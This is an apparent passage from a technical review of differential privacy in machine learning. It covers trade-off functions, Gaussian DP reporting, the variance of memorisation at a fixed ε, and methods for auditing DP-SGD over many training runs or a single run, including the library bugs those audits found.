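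$$f(\alpha) = \max\{0,\; 1 - \delta - e^{\varepsilon}\alpha,\; e^{-\varepsilon}(1 - \delta - \alpha)\}$$

which restates the two inequalities. Combining the functions for all the pairs gives a much tighter limit.

The trade-off functions of DP-SGD are usually close to a simple family. Imagine that the attacker sees one number, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and has to guess whether the curve's centre is 0 (non-member) or μ (member). The lowest false-negative rate is

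$$f_{\mu}(\alpha) = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \mu\right)$$

where Φ(z) is again the share of a standard bell curve below z. A procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian DP if no attack on it can do better than this. With μ = 1 and an FPR of 0.1%, the attacker has to flag only numbers above 3.09. Numbers from the member's curve exceed 3.09 in 1.8% of cases, so that is the highest TPR. The highest advantage is 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, or 0.38.

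Trade-off functions also combine over many training steps. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that if one step has the trade-off function f and the next has g, a single function computed from f and g limits every attack that uses both outputs. If the steps are Gaussian with parameters μ₁ and μ₂, the combined parameter is √(μ₁² + μ₂²).

Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, examined a published DP-SGD run that reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The (ε, δ) guarantee alone allows an attack with an FPR of 10% to have a TPR above 99.9%, but the run's full trade-off function limits the TPR to 61%. The run satisfies Gaussian DP with μ = 1.57, and the Gaussian trade-off curve is almost indistinguishable from the exact one.

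The next table repeats the comparison for procedures whose trade-off function is exactly Gaussian, using Gomez and colleagues' conversions from ε to μ at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| ε | μ | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR, from the pair | The same, from the Gaussian curve | Highest advantage, from the pair | The same, from the Gaussian curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27% | 0.24% | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.74% | 0.48% | 0.76 | 0.20 |
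| 4 | 0.92 | 5.5% | 1.5% | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 1.67 | 99.97% | 7.8% | 0.999 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 99.995% | 13.8% | 0.9999 | 0.68 |

At ε = 1, the bounds from the (ε, δ) pair are close to the Gaussian limits at low FPRs but overstate the highest advantage fourfold. At ε = 8, they are far too loose for both low FPRs and the highest advantage. The Gaussian limits are still worst cases, and a TPR of 7.8% at an FPR of 0.1% would be a serious leak, but they remain informative at ε = 8, where the pair's bounds are too loose to be useful.

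Single pairs also can't be compared across different values of δ. A Gaussian procedure with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ (μ = 1.26) protects records better than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ (μ = 1.31). Developers usually choose δ based on dataset size, so the ε values in two papers are often not comparable.

Gomez and colleagues therefore want developers to report μ. The developer computes the exact trade-off function with standard accounting software, then finds the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve never overstates the privacy that the exact function guarantees. This makes μ a valid guarantee even if the curve fits poorly. The developer can then compute the distance between the two curves. If it is below 0.01, the Gaussian figure overstates the highest advantage by at most 2 percentage points. In their tests, the distance was below 0.01 whenever DP-SGD used a noise multiplier of at least 2 and ran for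 at least 400 steps.

Some procedures satisfy an (ε, δ) guarantee but not μ-Gaussian differential privacy for any finite μ. One example is a procedure that publishes its entire dataset with probability δ and otherwise reveals nothing. A developer who can prove only an (ε, δ) guarantee has no μ to report.

### Reconstruction and attribute inference

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, carry the limits over to attacks other than membership inference. Their baseline is the best chance of success for somebody who has not seen the model but knows the distribution from which the target's record came. For any procedure with trade-off function f,

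$$\text{success rate} \le 1 - f(\text{baseline})$$

With the baseline in place of the FPR, the formula covers reconstruction, attribute inference and singling out (finding a description that fits exactly one person in the data). It holds even if the attacker has every other training record.

For a procedure with μ = 1, an attacker who had a 0.01% chance of guessing a record beforehand can raise it to at most 0.33%. A baseline of 10% can rise to at most 39%, and one of 50% to at most 84%. The gain over the baseline never exceeds the highest membership advantage, here 38 percentage points, so a developer can report that number as the worst-case gain for all of these attacks.

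Kulynych and colleagues applied the formula to the state-level results of the 2020 US census, which the Census Bureau released with ε = 10.6 at a δ of one in ten billion. The standard calculation from ε and δ gives an upper limit of more than 99 percentage points on an attacker's gain over the baseline. A more elaborate older method gives a limit of 73 points, and their formula gives 52. The tighter formula also lets a developer add less noise. When they fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to classify the sentiment of sentences and capped the worst-case gain at 15 points, it raised the model's accuracy from 52% to 70%.

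A developer can make the risk look small by choosing a low baseline. Kulynych and colleagues give the example of inferring HIV status from a model trained on medical records. The baseline might be the prevalence in the whole population for an attacker with no particular target, but much higher for one who has looked up the target's demographic details. They warn that a risk figure is trustworthy only if the baseline represents a realistic threat. Publishing the largest gain across all baselines avoids having to choose one.

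### What the guarantee leaves out

All of these limits apply to the unit by which neighbouring datasets differ. If that unit is one record and a person contributed k of them, *Tempered Sigmoid Activations for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2020) notes that the person's guarantee is only kε. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the highest possible TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is 0.27% for a patient with one record. For a patient with five records it is 14.8%, because the factor multiplying the FPR rises from e to e⁵, about 148.

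Developers can cap how many records each person contributes and prove the guarantee for people instead. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide to generating private synthetic data, treats the choice of unit and these caps as basic design decisions. Choosing a unit is harder for a language model trained on web pages, because details about one person may appear on many pages that nobody can link. Kulynych and colleagues consider a single document a more feasible unit in that case, but the limits then apply to the risk to a document, not to the person it mentions.

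Dependence between records also weakens the protection, because the guarantee limits the influence of one record, while other people's records may carry the same information. Humphries and colleagues give an extreme case in which all n training records are identical. Learning about one record then means learning about all n, and the limit on the likelihood ratio rises from e^ε to e^(nε), which is too weak to be useful.

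To test milder dependence, they changed the membership game so that members and non-members come from different groups, such as patients of different hospitals. They then ran ordinary, unadapted attacks on networks trained with DP.

- On census-style records of income, they used a clustering algorithm to split the data into two dissimilar groups and trained on one. For ε of 1 or more, the advantage was close to 1, although the limit for independent records at ε = 1 is 0.46.
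- With training data made up only of women, and non-members split equally between women and men, an attack on a model with ε = 0.01 did about as well as one on a model trained without DP on a balanced set.
- On heart disease records from four hospitals, training on one hospital and testing against the other three gave the attack a much higher advantage than shuffling all the records together.

Humphries and colleagues stress that these results do not break differential privacy. At ε = 0.01 the model hardly depends on any one woman's record. The attack succeeds because the model behaves differently on women, so it would also flag women who were never in the training data. In that respect the experiment measures what the model reveals about a group. This may not reassure the members, however, because if a hospital trains on nearly all of its patients, learning that the model came from that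 hospital is almost the same as learning who the members were.

Inferences about the population, like the one that raised Mary's premiums, are outside the guarantee by design.

The guarantee also covers only the procedure in the proof, and the code often runs a different one. Most proofs for DP-SGD assume that each step picks every record independently with a fixed probability. Developers usually shuffle the data and go through it in batches instead, yet report the ε for independent picks. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, explaining that independent picks are hard to implement efficiently for language models. They acknowledge recent work showing that the reported ε can then understate the privacy loss. Like others in the field, they also leave out the privacy loss from training many models on the private data to choose the best settings.

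### Same ε, different leakage

Hu and colleagues asked whether models with the same ε and δ leak similar amounts. They fine-tuned language models with DP-SGD or a close variant, changing the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate, and adjusted the noise each time to reach the same guarantee. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best model's improvement in predicting new text, to exclude models that leaked little only because they had learned nothing.

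One set of experiments used Llama 2 models and invented author profiles. Researchers asked a model what genre an author wrote in and counted how often the answer contained the right one. With ε = 8, some versions of the 7-billion-parameter model gave the right genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others did so for almost none. Another set used GPT-2 models and the Enron emails, and measured how short a prompt could make the model produce a secret such as a phone number. These results also varied widely. In both sets, the spread grew with ε and model size, and changing the random seed affected the results far less than changing the settings.

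Raising the batch size, the number of steps or the learning rate increased memorisation even though the noise was adjusted to keep ε fixed. The learning rate had the largest effect for a given proportional change. Guides recommend these same changes to improve accuracy, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy at a fixed ε will tend to choose a model that memorises more. Hu and colleagues suggest a lower learning rate with more computation over a higher one with less, and larger batches with fewer steps, when the total amount of training is the same.

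None of this contradicts the guarantee, which is only an upper limit, and at ε = 8 that limit rules out almost nothing. The profiles with the widest spread came from a version of the dataset that paraphrasing had expanded fourfold. Each fact therefore appeared in several records, so a guarantee for single records protected it even less.

The cause of the spread is still unclear. The proof for DP-SGD assumes that the attacker sees every noisy gradient. Such an attacker can work out the weights for any learning rate, so the learning rate does not enter the calculation of ε. An attacker who has only the finished model sees much less, and how much less may depend on the settings. Hu and colleagues tested this idea by estimating each finished model's ε with an audit. The estimates varied but had almost no relation to memorisation (a rank correlation of −0.13). The audit may have been too weak,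 or memorisation and ε may measure different things.

Hu and colleagues also hypothesize that the models differ in the rest of their trade-off functions. They simulated three configurations with 150, 500 and 2,000 steps, all calibrated to ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁶, and found that these had different guarantees at every other δ. Reporting μ or the whole curve would show such differences, but they point out that it would still not capture the effect of the learning rate.

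A regulator therefore cannot test one model with ε = 8, find that it leaks little, and approve every model with an ε of 8 or less. Another developer's settings could produce a model that has a smaller ε but leaks more. Where the sensitive information is well defined, such as patients' diagnoses, Hu and colleagues recommend limiting both ε and measured leakage, and choosing only among settings that meet both limits.

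## Auditing by repeated training

A differential privacy guarantee limits how accurate any attack can be, so the error rates of a single attack give a lower bound on ε. For example, if δ = 0 and an attack has a TPR of 30% at an FPR of 5%, then e^ε must be at least 6, so ε is at least about 1.8. A privacy audit measures these error rates by experiment. Because they are defined for one record over many training runs, the standard audit trains the same model hundreds or thousands of times. The auditor doesn't need to follow the privacy proof, and the experiment tests the code as well as the mathematics.

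### The steps of an audit

1. The auditor picks a dataset and a canary, the record whose leakage the audit will measure.
2. The auditor trains n models on the dataset with the canary and n models without it, using the developer's exact procedure and fresh randomness each time.
3. The auditor runs an attack on every model. The simplest choice is the low-loss attack.
4. The auditor counts the flags. The share of models with the canary that get a flag estimates the TPR, and the share of models without it that get one estimates the FPR.
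5. The auditor puts confidence limits on both rates and solves the DP inequality for the smallest ε consistent with them.

The usual limits are those of Clopper and Pearson, from 1934. They come directly from the binomial distribution, so they remain valid even if the attack makes no errors at all. The upper limit on the FPR is the true rate at which a count as low as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit on the TPR works the same way in the other direction. Each limit can fail 2.5% of the time, so both hold with at least 95% confidence. The result is

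$$\varepsilon \ge \max\left\{\ln\frac{\text{TPR}_{\text{low}} - \delta}{\text{FPR}_{\text{high}}},\ \ln\frac{1 - \text{FPR}_{\text{high}} - \delta}{1 - \text{TPR}_{\text{low}}},\ 0\right\}$$

The second term covers an attacker who is better at ruling the canary out than at detecting it.

Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models of each kind, and the attack flags 300 of those with the canary and 50 of those without it. With at least 95% confidence, the TPR is at least 27.2% and the FPR is at most 6.5%. With δ = 0, these bounds imply that ε is at least 1.4, whereas the raw rates would give 1.8. A developer who claims an ε of 1 for this procedure would therefore be wrong, at the same level of confidence. As Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea stress in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020), this confidence depends only on the randomness of the training runs, not on any assumption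 about the model.

### The ceiling on what an audit can show

Suppose that an attack on the same 2,000 models is perfect, flagging all 1,000 with the canary and none of the others. The true FPR could still be above zero. If it were 0.37%, the attack would get through 1,000 runs without a false positive 2.5% of the time, so 0.37% is the upper limit. The lower limit on the TPR is 99.63% for the same reason, and

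$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{0.9963}{0.0037} \approx 5.6$$

The number of runs therefore caps the result, however much the model leaks.

| Training runs of each kind | Highest ε a perfect attack can show (δ = 0, 95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 |
| 100,000 | 10.2 |

Ten times as many runs raise the largest ε that can be shown by about 2.3. Showing an ε of 8 takes about 11,000 runs with the target record and 11,000 without it, even if the attack never fails.

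### Choosing the threshold before seeing the results

An auditor has to choose a canary, an attack and a threshold. Trying many options and reporting whichever gives the largest ε invalidates the confidence limit. A 95% limit may overstate the leakage in up to 5% of audits, and the largest of many results is more likely to be an overestimate than a single result is. If an auditor tested 20 canaries independently, and each limit had a 5% chance of being too high, the chance that at least one was too high would be 64%.

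In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits where the true leakage was known. They drew scores from two bell curves, one for models with the canary and one for models without it, and ran 10,000 audits for each setting at 95% confidence. With the curves two standard deviations apart, reporting the best threshold overstated the leakage more often as the number of simulated training runs grew, in 1.8% of audits with 100 scores of each kind, 8.9% with 1,000 and 19.4% with 10,000. A threshold fixed in advance overstated it in less than 0.3% of audits.

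Such an error could make a correct implementation appear to violate its privacy guarantee. It went unnoticed for years because most audit results fell so far below the proven ε that an inflated result still looked plausible. Dorseuil and colleagues describe several valid ways to choose a threshold. All of them except fixing one threshold in advance lower the ceiling, which is calculated here for a perfect attack on 1,000 models of each kind.

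| Method | Highest ε it can show |
|---|---|
| Fix one threshold in advance | 5.6 |
| Choose the threshold on half of the models and measure the error rates on the other half | 4.9 |
| Fix 100 thresholds in advance and give each 1/100 of the allowed error (the Bonferroni correction) | 4.8 |
| Split the models into five groups, choose a threshold on each group in turn, measure on the other four, and give each result a fifth of the allowed error (K-fold) | 5.0 |
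| Add the same margin to the error rates at every threshold (the DKW inequality) | 3.1 |

A single threshold fixed in advance can give the strongest result, but it may be a poor threshold, and the auditor can't replace it after seeing the scores. With 1,000 runs, the DKW margin is 4.3 percentage points, which is much larger than any low FPR. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest K-fold as a reasonable default. They add that the auditor must also choose the method in advance, because reporting the best of several valid results is another form of selection. The auditor can choose canaries and attacks in advance too, by comparing them on trial models and then training new models for the audit.

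### Poisoned canaries

Jagielski and colleagues brought this kind of audit to machine learning. They wanted to know how much of the gap between DP-SGD's proven ε and the smaller leakage found by known attacks was due to real protection.

An ordinary record is a poor canary because the model may treat it much the same whether or not the record was in its training data. The researchers therefore used data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts records designed to change the model. A standard poisoning attack puts a small white square in the corner of some images and gives them a wrong label. The gradient clipping in DP-SGD weakens this attack. On photographs of clothing, the researchers never demonstrated an ε above 0.11 with the standard attack, even when they clipped the gradients but added no noise, which left the procedure with no privacy guarantee.

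Their replacement, ClipBKD, makes the canary's gradient easy to distinguish from the other records' gradients instead of making it large. It places the canary in the direction in which the training data vary least, so the other records add little variation to hide its effect. It also gives the canary the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The auditor can insert k copies to strengthen the signal, but must divide the measured ε by k, since the guarantee for k records is k times weaker.

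Jagielski and colleagues trained 500 models of each kind to choose a threshold and another 500 of each kind to measure the error rates. With that many models, the result cannot exceed 4.54 at 99% confidence. The table shows the results for a small neural network trained on the clothing photographs, with gradients clipped to length 1.

| Proven ε | Measured ε, same starting weights in every run | Measured ε, ordinary random starting weights |
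|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.27 |
| No noise, so no limit | 4.54 | 0.42 |

The researchers reported the best result from one, two, four or eight copies of the canary. Selecting the best of the four results could lower the confidence from 99% to 96% at worst.

Random starting weights hid most of the leakage, although the proof for DP-SGD doesn't account for them. With fixed starting weights, the proven ε was 4.2 to 7.7 times the measured ε across the three clipping lengths tested. Earlier theoretical work had lowered the proven ε for DP-SGD more than a thousandfold compared with the simplest analysis. Jagielski and colleagues concluded that no further improvement of that size was possible, because a proven limit can't be lower than the leakage an attack has already shown.

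### Attackers with more access

The remaining gap could mean that the proof overestimated the leakage or that the attacks were too weak. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested this by giving the attacker more power in six stages, up to everything the proof allows.

| Attack | What the attacker adds to training | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| API access | A random ordinary record | The finished model's answers |
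| Static poison | A specially designed record | The finished model |
| Intermediate poison | A specially designed record | The model after every step |
| Adaptive poison | A record redesigned during training | The model after every step |
| Gradient | A gradient of the attacker's choice | The model after every step |
| Dataset | A chosen gradient, with a chosen dataset around it | The model after every step |

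The weakest attacker, which used the low-loss attack, detected little leakage. On CIFAR-10, with a proven ε of 4, it had a TPR of 1.7% and an FPR of 0.2% over 1,000 trials. Those rates alone would give an ε of 2.1. But the FPR is based on about two false positives, and the confidence limits allow a TPR as low as about 1.0% and an FPR as high as about 0.7%, so the audit could only show that ε was at least 0.31. On MNIST, the attack did little better than guessing, perhaps because handwritten digits look so alike that adding one hardly changes the model. These experiments took 3,000 GPU hours, although the networks were small by today's standards.

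Specially designed records raised the measured ε on every dataset. Letting the attacker see the model after every training step, rather than only the finished model, raised it surprisingly little. The most powerful attacker, who controlled both the gradient and the dataset, reached the proven limit on MNIST models with an ε of 2.

The proof is therefore tight in the worst case, and nobody can prove a much smaller ε for DP-SGD without assuming a weaker attacker. The first experiment does not show that ordinary records are at less risk than the proof allows, because a better attack might detect more leakage.

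### Audits that nearly match the proof

The dataset attack needed an artificial dataset. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and others, 2023) came close to the proven ε on ordinary datasets, with far fewer training runs. Its attacker still sees every step and inserts chosen gradients. The audit needs fewer runs because it uses the trade-off function.

Because DP-SGD is usually close to Gaussian DP, an auditor can assume that shape, measure the error rates wherever they are easiest to estimate, and infer the rest of the curve. The limit on μ is

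$$\mu \ge \Phi^{-1}(1 - \text{FPR}_{\text{high}}) - \Phi^{-1}(1 - \text{TPR}_{\text{low}})$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ. In the example with 300 and 50 flags, the limits of 27.2% and 6.5% give a μ of at least 0.90. That corresponds to an ε of about 3.9 at δ = 10⁻⁵, compared with 1.4 from the direct calculation. The ceiling also rises. A perfect attack on 1,000 models of each kind now shows an ε of about 36 instead of 5.6.

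This gain depends on assuming that the trade-off curve is Gaussian. A procedure with a different curve, such as one that publishes one bit about the canary and sometimes flips it, could produce the same 27.2% and 6.5% with an ε of only 1.4. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that audits reported as tight have relied on this extrapolation and on choosing the best threshold after seeing the results, and that either can inflate ε.

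Dorseuil and colleagues repeated the 2023 audit on CIFAR-10 models 16 times and calculated the limit with and without a valid choice of threshold. The table gives the averages.

| Proven ε | Measured ε, best threshold chosen afterwards | Measured ε, best valid method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 3.11 | 1.84 |
| 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| 16 | 14.08 | 11.95 |

The correction removes almost the whole result at ε = 1 but only 15% of it at ε = 16. Part of the drop occurs because the valid methods are more cautious than they need to be, so the true leakage probably lies between the two columns or above them. The direct calculation would need more than 500,000 runs of each kind to reach even the corrected 11.95. The 2020 audit had already chosen its threshold on separate models, and the same re-analysis raised its results by 16% to 40% because K-fold used the scores more efficiently.

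### Audits that see only the finished model

The privacy proof for DP-SGD assumes that an attacker sees every intermediate model, and a hospital that publishes only the finished model reveals less than that. For models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression, theorists have proved that hiding the intermediate models gives a stronger guarantee. Nasr and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody had a comparable proof for deep networks. Audits that give the attacker limited access show how much protection hiding the intermediate models might add.

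Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) gave the attacker only the finished model but started training from weights chosen to make it as sensitive as possible to the canary. The audit can do this because the privacy guarantee covers any starting weights. Dorseuil and colleagues' re-analysis used 500 models of each kind and trained only the last layer. A valid method gave an ε of 2.74 when the proven value was 4, and 8.06 when it was 10, compared with 3.47 and 9.14 from the original method.

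Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2025) also hid the intermediate models, but let the attacker insert chosen gradients during training. On a housing dataset, with 5,000 runs per audit, the corrected ε was 6.60 for a proven value of 8 and 18.94 for a proven value of 24.

Kim, Varshney and Alabi (2026), in *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning*, also start from bad weights but don't use a threshold. They train a neural network to estimate the Rényi divergence, which measures how much the losses on the canary differ with and without it in the training data. They report that their lower limits are higher than those from earlier black-box audits. Their simplest confidence limit requires few assumptions, but for a divergence of order 2 at 95% confidence, the auditor has to subtract 3.0 from the estimate, so smaller estimates don't establish any leakage.

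This evidence suggests that hiding the training steps does not reliably protect a model. But the audits whose measured ε came closest to the proven ε needed unfavourable starting weights or inserted gradients, and a developer who controls the training can rule out both. For an ordinary run with random starting weights, the measured ε is often much lower than the proven one. The gap could be real protection that nobody has yet proved, or auditors may not have found the right canary.

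Modi and colleagues show how hard it is to tell whether a low audited ε reflects a loose proof or a weak audit. They added a filter to DP-SGD that periodically scores each record, for example by the size of its gradient, and drops the highest scorers from further training. They proved that the filter leaves the privacy guarantee unchanged, because two datasets that differ in one record still differ by at most one record after filtering. With the filter, audits that used inserted records and saw only the finished model gave an ε close to zero, with almost no loss of accuracy. Either the filtered procedure is much more private than its proof shows, or, as Modi and colleagues acknowledge, auditors need new tests that work despite the filter.

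### Errors that audits have found

If an audit's lower bound on ε is above the claimed ε, the proof or the code is wrong, unless the result is due to chance. Tramèr and colleagues reported such a case in *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022). The published code for a new private training method had a claimed ε of 0.21, but their audit showed that the true ε was at least 2.79. The code miscalculated how much one record could change the gradients, so it added too little noise.

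Auditing by repeated training can show that something is wrong without showing where. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a tool that checks the code directly instead of training many models. The tool runs a program once on a dataset and records the inputs and output of every call to a function that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers and makes each of those calls return the recorded output. Everything outside the noise functions should now behave identically, and the inputs to those functions should differ by no more than the program declares. Any other difference is a fault, and the tool shows which call caused it.

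They tested 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 privacy violations, including these:

- A function in SmartNoise limited extreme values in the data and then computed its result from the original, unlimited data. A single outlier could therefore have an arbitrarily large effect.
- A method in Synthcity could set the scale of its noise to zero, so that it released the exact value.
- The linear regression in Diffprivlib used only the lower end of each variable's range to work out how much noise to add, and ignored the upper end.
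- MOSTLY AI's software ran two noisy calculations on the same column but counted the privacy cost of only one, so the true ε could be twice the reported value.

The tool found no violations in the libraries from OpenDP, JAX Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy and PipelineDP, or in Google's clustering code. These results do not prove that this code is free of violations, because the tool checks only the datasets and program paths that someone runs. The faulty implementations may contain further errors, because Cebere and colleagues stopped at the first fault in each.

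They also flagged Opacus, Meta's widely used library for DP-SGD, because it calculates the expected batch size from the number of training records. An earlier audit of Opacus on small datasets had measured an ε of about 2.5 where the library reported about 1.2. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the standard analysis of DP-SGD itself.

That analysis treats the noisy sum of clipped gradients as the output of each step. Real training code then divides the sum by a batch size before updating the weights. Dividing by a fixed, public number would reveal nothing more, but some implementations divide by the expected batch size (the number of records times the sampling probability) and others by the actual batch size. Both can change when one record joins the dataset. The division also shrinks the noise, so an attacker who sees the update can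 estimate the divisor from the spread of the noise.

Suppose one dataset has four records, its neighbour has five, and every batch contains every record. The noise is 20% smaller with five records than with four. From one update to a model with 26,010 weights, the attacker gets 26,010 samples of the noise, enough to estimate its spread to within about half a percent. A single update therefore identifies the dataset almost for certain, and adding more noise doesn't help because the attacker is measuring the noise itself.

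Wang and colleagues correct the standard analysis by accounting for the division at each step. Their guarantee weakens as the number of weights grows, whereas the standard guarantee does not depend on the number of weights. They audited single training steps of four published methods, using datasets of four and five real images and 10,000 trials for each result. All four methods leaked more than the standard analysis allows.

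The evidence is weaker for datasets of realistic size. With 60,000 records, adding one changes the expected batch size by only one part in 60,000. Wang and colleagues calculate that the guarantee for a single step is still noticeably weaker than claimed when the code divides by the expected batch size, but close to the claim for the method they tested that divides by the actual batch size. Their guarantee is exact only when every batch contains every record. With ordinary small batches, the calculation shows that the standard proof does not cover the code, but it does not show that the model leaks more than claimed. Their audit can't settle whether it does, because it takes too much computing on large datasets.

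## Auditing from a single training run

Showing an ε of 8 by repeated training takes about 22,000 training runs. That is possible for a small image classifier, but training one large language model can take thousands of GPU-days, and developers usually train it only once. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) presents a way to audit a model from that one run, using thousands of canaries instead of thousands of models.

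### Many coins, one model

1. The auditor prepares m canaries and flips a fair coin for each. Canaries that land heads join the training data and the rest stay out. All the ordinary records are members, as usual.
2. The developer trains one model.
3. The auditor gives each canary a score. In a black-box audit, the score is how far the loss on the canary fell between the starting weights and the finished model. In a white-box audit, it is how closely the weight updates followed the canary's clipped gradient, added up over all the steps.
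4. The auditor guesses "member" for the highest scores and "non-member" for the lowest, and abstains on the rest.
5. The auditor counts the correct guesses and converts the count into a lower limit on ε.

The conversion starts from the limit on an attacker's belief. With δ = 0 and a fair coin, a guess about one canary is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Steinke and colleagues proved that r guesses from one model do no better than r separate tosses of a coin that lands right with that probability:

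$$\Pr[\text{correct guesses} \ge v] \;\le\; \Pr\!\left[\text{Binomial}\!\left(r,\ \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}\right) \ge v\right]$$

This limit is tight for δ = 0, because a procedure that publishes every coin but reports each one wrongly with probability 1/(1 + e^ε) reaches it exactly.

Suppose an auditor makes 100 guesses and all of them are right. If ε were 3, each guess would have a 95.3% chance of being right, and all 100 would be right only 0.8% of the time. At an ε of about 3.5, that chance reaches 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 3.5.

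| Correct guesses out of 100 | ε if the accuracy were exact | Lower limit on ε at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | no limit | 3.5 |
| 95 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 75 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 60 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

Abstaining on uncertain canaries can give the auditor a much higher lower bound on ε. Suppose the auditor is sure about 100 of 1,000 canaries and right about all of them. Stopping there gives a lower bound of 3.5. Guessing the other 900 at random would bring the total to about 550 right out of 1,000, which gives a lower bound of only about 0.1.

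### Why ordinary confidence limits do not apply

The confidence limits in a multi-run audit treat each model as an independent trial, which is correct because each training run has its own randomness. In a single-run audit, all the guesses are about one model, so they share the same randomness. An unusual set of starting weights could raise every canary's score at once, and two similar canaries can make each other look like members. If 100 guesses tend to be right or wrong together, a perfect score is much less surprising than it would be if they were independent.

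In 2021, Malek Esmaeili and colleagues had suggested testing many canaries at once, but nobody had proved that limits calculated this way were valid. The standard alternative treats all the canaries as one group and divides the result by their number, m, as Jagielski and colleagues did with copies of a canary. The result is then close to zero when m is in the thousands.

Steinke and colleagues instead start from the finished model and reveal the coins one at a time. Suppose the auditor already knows the first 40 coins. The 41st was still a fair coin, and including its canary changes the probability of ending up with this particular model by at most a factor of e^ε. The odds on the 41st coin are therefore at most e^ε to 1, however the first 40 guesses turned out. The same bound holds for every coin, so the number of correct guesses is no more likely to reach any given total than the number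 of heads in independent tosses with those odds, even when the guesses depend on one another. The proof requires the coins to be fair and independent, which the auditor can ensure by flipping them.

A δ above zero weakens the result more than one might expect, because a procedure could concentrate its permitted failures in a rare bad run. An auditor who wants 95% confidence has to allow for the audited run being among the 5% in which that happens. With 100,000 canaries and 1,500 guesses, this multiplies δ by about 1,300, so a δ of 10⁻⁵ could account for more than one percentage point of accuracy. That difference matters because accuracies of 98% and 99% imply quite different values of ε.

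Steinke and colleagues measured how far the audit's lower limit falls below the true ε, using an idealised procedure that publishes the results of 100,000 coin flips with Gaussian noise added to each. The procedure's true ε is 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The audit's best lower limit was 2.675, from 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510. That is nearly 40% below the true value, even though the coin flips did not affect one another and the scores were as informative as possible.

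### Results on image classifiers

The main experiments trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD at δ = 10⁻⁵. In the white-box audit, the auditor saw every step and inserted 5,000 artificial gradients as canaries. Each canary was nonzero for only one weight, and no two canaries used the same weight.

| Proven ε | One-run lower limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

At ε = 8, the canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%, so a developer could audit a model and still use it. Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, so the real confidence is somewhat below the stated 95%.

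In the black-box audit, the auditor could insert only images, either mislabelled or ordinary, and saw only the finished model. The results depended heavily on the number of canaries, because the auditor had too little evidence if there were too few and the model could not memorise them all if there were too many. Adding ordinary training images made the limits much looser, but made no difference in the white-box audit.

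Some canaries are harder to learn than others, which weakens these audits. LiRA accounts for this with shadow models, but a single run provides none. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (Liu, Boglioni and colleagues, 2025) presents a black-box attack that instead predicts a separate threshold for each canary.

### Leakage that one run cannot detect

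With the best canary and enough runs, a multi-run audit can get arbitrarily close to the true ε. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, proved that a one-run audit may never get close, however many canaries it uses. They give three examples of procedures that have no privacy at all (their ε is infinite) but look almost perfectly private in a one-run audit.

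- A procedure publishes only whether the number of included canaries is odd or even. Anyone who knows every coin but one can work out the last with certainty. The one-run auditor knows none of them, so each coin is still 50/50 after seeing the output, and half of the guesses will be wrong.
- A procedure picks one training record at random and publishes it. The auditor can be certain about that record but learns nothing about the others. At 95% confidence, it takes at least five correct guesses in a row to show any leakage.
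- A procedure publishes its whole dataset with a probability of 1% and otherwise publishes nothing. In 99 audits out of 100, there is nothing to find. A multi-run audit with only a few runs has the same problem.

The odd-or-even procedure is an example of interference, where the effects of several canaries mix in the output so that the auditor cannot tell them apart. The term comes from *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025), which treats the coins as a message, training as a noisy channel and the auditor as the receiver. The odd-or-even procedure sends only one bit, which cannot carry a message of 1,000 coins. It is still a total failure under differential privacy, whose definition allows for an attacker who already knows the other 999 coins.

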